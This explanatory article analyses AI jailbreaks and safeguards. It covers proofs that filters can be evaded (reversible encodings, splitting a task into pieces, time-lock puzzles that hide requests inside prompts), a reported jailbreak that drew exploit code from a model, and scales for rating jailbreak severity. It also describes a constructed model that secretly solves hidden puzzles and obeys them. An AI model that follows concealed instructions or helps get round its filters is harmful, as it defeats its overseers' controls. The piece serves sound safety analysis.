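Some researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail, however well developers build them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that sees only the model's output and judges it by its meaning. They make three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the result, and the filter doesn't know which code they are using.
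- If an answer is forbidden, so is any coded version that the user can decode.

Suppose the filter permits one answer, such as a soup recipe, and forbids another. Some reversible code swaps these two answers and leaves every other text unchanged. If the user and the model are using that code, the soup recipe encodes the forbidden answer, so the filter has to block it. The same argument applies to every permitted answer, so a filter that satisfies the assumptions must either permit everything or forbid everything.

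The proof is correct, but it requires the filter to block any text that *could* have a forbidden meaning. A useful filter can pass the soup recipe because hardly anyone has given it another meaning. Real models may also make mistakes with complicated codes, although a programming tool helps them follow one exactly.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover filters that see the request and the answer together, or detectors that use the model's internal representations. Exchange classifiers belong to the first group and probes to the second. The request may reveal the code to an exchange classifier, and a probe may detect the forbidden subject if the model represents it internally before encoding it.

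Their paper makes two other arguments that apply more widely. One uses Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, which implies that no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but antivirus companies still find the problem hard in practice.

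The other argument is that attackers can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. Even a filter that judges every piece correctly can't stop a user from collecting them in separate conversations. The attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, so this method helps an expert more than a beginner. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the whole problem as one of computer security, with controls on who can use a model and which tools it can reach.

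### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter has to use much less compute than the model it protects, or it would cost too much to run on every message. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can sometimes exploit the difference in compute.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A standard puzzle is to find

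r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. The number n is the product of two primes that only the puzzle's maker knows. For a tiny example, take the primes 7 and 11, so n = 77, with r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times, keeping the remainder at each step:

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16.

The maker can use a shortcut. Dividing the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the maker can compute 2⁴ = 16 and get the same answer at once. When the primes and t are very large, cryptographers believe that solving the puzzle requires a long series of steps and that using more computers in parallel doesn't help.

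In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides it in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that must finish much sooner can't solve it. Ball and colleagues prove that no such filter can reliably tell these prompts from innocent ones, assuming that time-lock puzzles are secure and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide among.

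The result is about a model they built for the purpose, which looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. They accept that this behaviour is contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography that first seemed artificial have later led to real attacks. Two more of their theorems show that an attacker can defeat even filters with much more computing time, but in these the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key.

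Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about outputs. For any model, they can construct another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This time they also construct the definition of harm, so that recognising a harmful answer means solving a very hard puzzle. The theorem might be relevant to a business plan whose damage only becomes clear years later. It matters less for plain weapons instructions because, as they note, output filters are simple to build when harm is easy to recognise.

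Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no fast external filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that external filters cannot make an AI system safe. The theorems don't show that today's chatbots solve hidden puzzles, or that a filter can't stop most of the attacks people use.

The theorems also don't rule out detectors with access to a model's internals. A probe can be fast because the model has already done the slow computation needed to interpret the prompt, and the model's activations may contain the result. This avoids the obstacle in the proof but doesn't guarantee that the probe will detect that result.

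### FAR.AI's minimum standard

In FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, Timm and colleagues propose that every leading model should resist well-known attacks, using defences that competitors already run in their products. This goal is much more modest than a guarantee. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered form of these attacks should reliably produce practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

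Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met this standard in the tests behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, but Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 did not.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July.

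For developers who fall short, they recommend filters that check both requests and answers against the whole conversation, along with probes and training on the instruction hierarchy. They also suggest monitoring the model's private reasoning, because a model that disguises its answer may first write the harmful content plainly there. Their last recommendation is to test combinations of attacks as well as single techniques.

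*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as a minimum and warns that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. Like the leaderboard tests, version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks. It also sets no limit on false positives, so a developer could meet it by blocking every question about chemistry, biology or computer security. Anthropic had already widened Fable 5's safety margin when FAR.AI tested it in mid-July.

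## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict an AI model for the first time, because of a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed scale for measuring it. Anthropic published a draft scale within days of the model's return.

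### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in a defensive security programme called Project Glasswing could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards meant to block the most dangerous of these abilities.

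Testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. But the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS that cites Anthropic's documentation.

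Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The report reached US officials. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the two models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

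Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new safety classifier. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

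Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It says that in a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified the 99% figure, but in its announcement Anthropic credits CAISI only with a broader judgement, that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

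Anthropic gave no figure for the resulting increase in false positives. The Resilient Cyber article describes a false positive its author encountered while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

### The dispute over the Amazon report

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The demonstration the company had seen turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic added that other public models could find them without any bypass.

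Anthropic later reported that in its comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of them. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who reviewed the report, also considered the work ordinary defence.

The government said much less in public. According to CNAS, the administration described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic says the order cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. Outsiders therefore know why Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but can't check what the government thought it showed.

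There is still reason for concern, because Fable 5's safeguards are the main thing separating its users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and Amazon's researchers got past some of them within days. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the technique may be able to expose more than the researchers obtained. An assessor would also want to try it on harder targets and with different wording.

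Anthropic's description of the work as routine doesn't fully fit its own categories. Most of what Amazon obtained belongs in the low-risk category, because other models could find the same flaws, but the exploit code seems to belong in the high-risk category, which Fable 5 should block. Anthropic's evidence about weaker models supports the claim that the method gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards failed, so the method could still have been a real jailbreak.

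### Why a single jailbreak is a poor test

Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. The company doubts that any model can resist every jailbreak, and it argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. It does think the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

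CNAS agrees that every model is vulnerable in principle, but adds that developers can still make attacks much harder. Resilient Cyber cites a stronger claim by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST. In June 2026 he published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt, except a filter that blocks everything, which would be useless.

Impossibility results of this kind don't show how much work the next jailbreak will take or what an attacker will gain from it. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, while the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the model with look-alike characters and fictional stories, according to Resilient Cyber. A government that only asks whether a jailbreak exists would treat a trivial one the same as a catastrophic one.

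### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July, after working on it with its Glasswing partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain (G)** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools and information that are already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
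- **Breadth (B)** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization (W)** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- **Discoverability (D)** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores 0.

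Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that takes weeks of expert prompting but produces an attack few security specialists could write has high capability gain and low ease of weaponization. If anyone can paste in a single prompt but it produces only a textbook network scan, ease of weaponization is high and capability gain is low. Unreliable output also lowers capability gain, because only someone who is already an expert can pick out the few correct answers.

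The assessor adds up the scores and looks up the total in a table of bands:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

There is one exception. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. In symbols,

provisional level = 0 if G = 0, and band(G + B + W + D) otherwise.

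Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's examples include a jailbreak that developers can't fix soon and one that becomes much worse when combined with another known problem.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, and adding scores suits a scale like that. If every extra point multiplied the danger by some factor k, the four axes together would multiply it by

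k^G × k^B × k^W × k^D = k^(G + B + W + D).

But because k⁰ is 1, not 0, a sum alone would give a high rating to a useless jailbreak that was public and easy to use, so the scale needs a separate rule for zero gain. The drawback is that two assessors could rate a public, one-prompt jailbreak several levels apart even if they disagree only about whether its gain is 0 or 1. One would stop at CJS-0, while the other would add full marks for discoverability and ease.

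Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon jailbreak would also be CJS-0, because its capability gain would be zero.

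### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's severity can change even though the model does the same thing. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that much software uses to record events. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and became public in December 2021.

Two of Anthropic's hypothetical cases take place in December 2021. A jailbroken model finds the Log4Shell flaw when, by assumption, no other tool or model can. The attacker gains a way into a huge number of systems that their owners don't know how to protect, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is serious. A technique that could find only this flaw would score zero for breadth, but assessors could still raise the final level, because the draft counts a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

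In the third case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell again. Every vulnerability scanner now detects the flaw and anyone can read about it, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a level, because that rule applies within a single assessment and this is a new assessment made against newer tools.

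The discoverability score can instead rise, going from 0 to the maximum when someone posts a confidential jailbreak online. An old rating can therefore be too high because public tools have improved, or too low because the technique has leaked. Assessors would need to date their ratings and repeat them.

Measuring gain against public tools also makes one company's rating depend on its competitors' models. If another developer releases a similarly capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of the better-protected model gives attackers less that is new, so the jailbreak's rating falls. The lower rating fairly describes what the jailbreak adds, but if several developers rated their own jailbreaks this way, each could cite the others' models. All the ratings would then fall as dangerous abilities became easier to get, so a low CJS level doesn't mean that the ability is harmless.

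### Comparison with CVSS

Anthropic modelled its proposal on CVSS, and the two have a similar structure. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the base score is roughly the sum of one part for impact and another for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and it is zero if there is no impact. The individual axes match less closely:

| CJS axis | Closest measure in CVSS | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability | CVSS measures damage to the affected system, whatever other tools the attacker has |
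| Breadth | None | CVSS scores one flaw at a time |
| Ease of weaponization | Attack complexity, and the access or user action an attack needs | CVSS considers obstacles in the target system, not skill at prompting a model |
| Discoverability | Exploit maturity, which is outside the base score | CVSS considers whether attack code exists or is in use, not how hard the flaw is to find |

The CJS scale differs most from CVSS in rating capability gain. Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS base score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because the flaw can do as much damage to an unpatched server as before. The CJS scale instead rates the jailbreak that reveals the flaw, so its rating can fall to zero while the server remains just as exposed.

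Resilient Cyber warns that the new scale could repeat a problem with CVSS. Organisations used base scores to decide what to repair first, but research cited in the article found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision process based on more of the context.

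The same could happen with jailbreaks. A technique might work equally well on a customer service chatbot and on an agent that controls a company's servers, but the agent could do far more damage. The four axes don't include what data the model can reach or what it can do without approval. Each company would have to add that information itself, and Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't, as happened with CVSS. This objection applies more to using a CJS level to manage a particular company's security than to Anthropic's main purpose, letting developers and governments compare jailbreaks of a general model.

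### Other proposals

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. *Universality* resembles breadth, but it also covers jailbreaks that work across unrelated subjects, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the model's output is, and it is rated low for abilities already available. *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method, and it combines parts of Anthropic's last two axes.

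The fourth, *depth*, has no counterpart in the CJS scale. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a longer conversation or an agent on an extended task. This could matter a great deal for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps, because a jailbreak that fails after the first reply might help with only one of them.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is also based on CVSS. It ranks jailbreak methods by how well they work across different models, topics and scenarios. This is useful for comparing techniques, but a method could work on many models without giving an attacker anything hard to find elsewhere.

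The Frontier Model Forum's rating system followed in November 2026. The headline of Ferreira's report in Tom's Hardware calls it "CVSS-style" and names three criteria: capability gains, scope, and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match Anthropic's first three axes, but there is no obvious counterpart to discoverability. If the Forum has left it out, publishing a technique would not raise the technique's rating, even though defenders would have much less time to respond.

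The Forum has broader backing than Anthropic's draft. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic had already named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners in drafting its scale, so the Forum adds Meta and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not a member, although its Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four leading models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. Membership doesn't commit a company to using the Forum's ratings.

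A shared scale would fit into the members' existing safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all members have published frameworks that identify advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds beyond which a model could enable serious harm unless the developer adds safeguards. A severe jailbreak would show that those safeguards were not working well enough, while a minor one might not change the developer's assessment.

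### Who does the grading

Developers have more reason to play down jailbreaks of their own models if a high severity rating could lead a government to take a model offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update safeguards, and don't promise to act. FAR.AI tests models for many of these developers before release, so less established researchers probably have even less influence.

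The CJS draft answers part of this criticism. Researchers can use its written criteria to challenge a rating, at least for cyber jailbreaks, and a developer can't simply overrule a high total. But the developer may still choose the scores that go into the total. Capability gain is the most important score, because a zero ends the process before anyone considers the other axes. That score depends on which other models and tools are compared, and in June Anthropic chose them and ran the tests.

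Resilient Cyber accepts that it is sensible for developers to start the work, but argues that an independent body should take it over. It suggests OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members of that project. Similarly, an international association of security teams maintains CVSS. Software companies often score flaws in their own products, but others can use the same public formula and publish a different result.

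CNAS proposes that the government make the assessment. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from several companies and rate the risk. The rating would determine the response, which could range from a repair to identity checks on users or, in the worst cases, the end of public access. The developer would no longer make the comparison itself. But the government could have a conflict of interest too, because if it has already ordered a model offline, it has a reason to defend that decision.

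Anthropic describes its scale as an early draft and says that any scoring method will be imperfect. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It has offered designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with help from its technical staff. CAISI could use that access to establish what a model adds to existing tools before its release, so the next dispute would not have to rely on the developer's comparison.
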